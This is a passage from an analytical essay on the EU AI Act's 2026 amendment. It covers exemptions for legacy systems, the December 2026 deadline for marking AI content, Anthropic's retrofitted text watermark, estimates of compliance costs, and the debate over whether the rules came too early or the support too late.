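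Competition works against the incentive to leave exempted systems unchanged. AI is improving so quickly that a general-purpose assistant from 2027 will probably be hard to sell in 2029, so its provider will redesign it anyway. A tool that only ranks job applications may stay useful for longer, but large employers may insist on a compliant product, especially if they worry about discrimination claims. The exemption probably matters most for narrow, stable systems that customers rarely replace.

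Providers can also avoid the high-risk requirements by deciding that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk. They have to document that decision and register the system, but the amendment cut the information they must publish. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a summary of an analysis by several campaign groups, objects that this will make the decisions harder for outsiders to check. US agencies' reclassifications were also hard for outsiders to check.

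### Four months to start marking AI content

The Act is much stricter with older systems on marking AI-generated content. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect that AI made it. This duty applied immediately to systems launched since 2 August 2026, while systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, with no exemption for unchanged designs. As Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher.

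Marking had been largely voluntary until then, according to a Politico report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026). The United Nations University pointed out that in August older models of Anthropic's Claude were still unmarked. Anthropic promised in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) to add marks to them "over the coming months".

By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models, including Claude Opus 3, which dates from 2024. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

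The retrofit was quick partly because it didn't require retraining. When several next words are about equally suitable, software normally uses a random number to choose among them. The watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit the pattern and estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved. Anthropic says this adds no tokens, has a negligible effect on speed, and doesn't change the price of running the model.

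Anthropic was also able to adapt an existing method, which Google DeepMind had published in 2024 and based on a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Anthropic hasn't said what the engineering cost, so there is no figure for *k*, but it is probably close to 1, as it was for filters around a model.

The marks still don't identify all AI-written text. Text that Claude wrote before the retrofit stays unmarked, and a thorough rewrite removes the mark. Short passages, facts and computer code allow little choice of words, so they carry little or no signal. As of early December, Anthropic offered its text detector only to selected groups, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, so most readers couldn't check a passage. As with filters, people who run their own copy of an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

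Evidence about other companies is weaker. On 18 November the European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories to a voluntary code on marking and labelling, 103 of them to the section for providers. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. But signing is only a promise to comply, and some of the 103 sell marking tools rather than AI that generates content. Anthropic's table is better evidence because it names each model, though it is the company's own account. Outsiders would need to generate and test samples from many systems to find out how complete the retrofit was.

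凤凰网 reported that the EU was still writing common technical standards for marking when the December deadline arrived, but providers could follow the code instead. This supports Caroli's view that a rule can take effect before its standards are finished, at least where the task is narrow and someone has already developed a method.

### What compliance costs

Estimates of the cost of complying with the Act vary widely. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, cite two. In 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act, Laurer and colleagues estimated that compliance could make up as much as 17% of the total cost of an AI system. In 2024, Koh and colleagues put the cost of compliance as high as €400,000 for some kinds of system.

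The two figures agree only for a system that costs about €2.4 million, since €400,000 is 17% of that. For a system costing €200,000, the first estimate gives at most €34,000, less than a tenth of the second. Both are upper limits, and they may include different things. For example, a company can set up one quality management system and use it for several products, so the cost per product depends on how many products share the system.

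Neither figure separates new systems from existing ones, so neither shows how much more it costs to retrofit controls than to build them in from the start. The 17% is a share of the whole system's cost.

Article 111 could eventually supply the pairs of similar products needed to measure *k*. From December 2027, some providers will build the required controls into new products, while others will add them to older products during a redesign. Providers of systems for public authorities are a particularly useful group because they must retrofit by August 2030 whether or not they want to redesign.

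### What early preparation was worth

A provider that prepared for August 2026 can keep most of its work because the amendment kept the core requirements. But the amendment softened the duty to train staff about AI, dropped the plan for a compulsory monitoring template, and narrowed the definition of a safety component. A provider of AI for machinery may have more to redo, since those systems now fall mainly under separate machinery rules.

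Spending the money too soon costs the provider relatively little by itself. At a discount rate of 5% a year, paying €400,000 in August 2026 instead of December 2027 costs about €25,000. If the provider has to redo a fifth of the work to meet the final standards, that adds €80,000, or somewhat less in 2026 money.

The exemption makes a bigger difference. A rival that did nothing and first sold its product before December 2027 can put off spending the whole €400,000 until it redesigns the product, which may never happen. The provider that prepared has better controls and protected its users sooner, but it gets little reward for either under the law.

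Companies may take this into account when they prepare for the next deadline. Suppose a provider has to decide a year in advance whether to build a control. If it is certain the duty will apply, the break-even formula favours building early when *k* is above 1.05. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that lawmakers will postpone the date and exempt its product, the break-even *k* rises to 1.75. AlgorithmWatch makes the related political argument that reopening laws before they apply gives powerful companies a second chance to weaken them.

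### Rules too early or support too late

The delay can be taken as evidence that the rules came too early, because lawmakers wrote the requirements before anyone had worked out how to test for them. Raposo's Verfassungsblog criticism of the Act's design fits this reading. According to an article on the European law site Jean Monnet Saar, the amendment's piecemeal changes are hard to interpret even for scholars who have studied the field for years.

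AlgorithmWatch draws the opposite conclusion, that the EU should have provided guidance, money and standards on time instead of reopening the law. The missing enforcement authorities are good evidence for this, since a government can hire inspectors before every technical detail is settled. While the EU catches up, providers can sell high-risk systems without the Act's safeguards, and the people those systems harm bear the consequences.

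The marking rule suggests that early legislation can work when the support is ready, but it is only limited evidence for the high-risk duties, because marking is one task with a published method and those duties cover many tasks. December 2027 will be a better test. If the standards are finished and providers can meet the existing requirements, late support was probably the main problem. If providers still can't meet them with the standards and authorities in place, Raposo's explanation becomes more convincing.

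The EU could also have postponed fewer of the duties. It delayed logging and documentation together with the accuracy requirements and conformity assessments, which depend more heavily on standards. If providers had started keeping basic records in August 2026, they would have spent some money and might have had to change the format later. But they would have gained 16 months of evidence about how their systems behave, which they can't collect afterwards.

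The amendment lets providers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, before the high-risk duties start, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. AlgorithmWatch worries that this will make it normal to feed such data into AI systems. The law requires companies to keep the data strictly secure and to delete it once they have corrected the bias. An employer with the hiring software could use this permission to avoid the gaps that made many of New York's bias audits hard to interpret.
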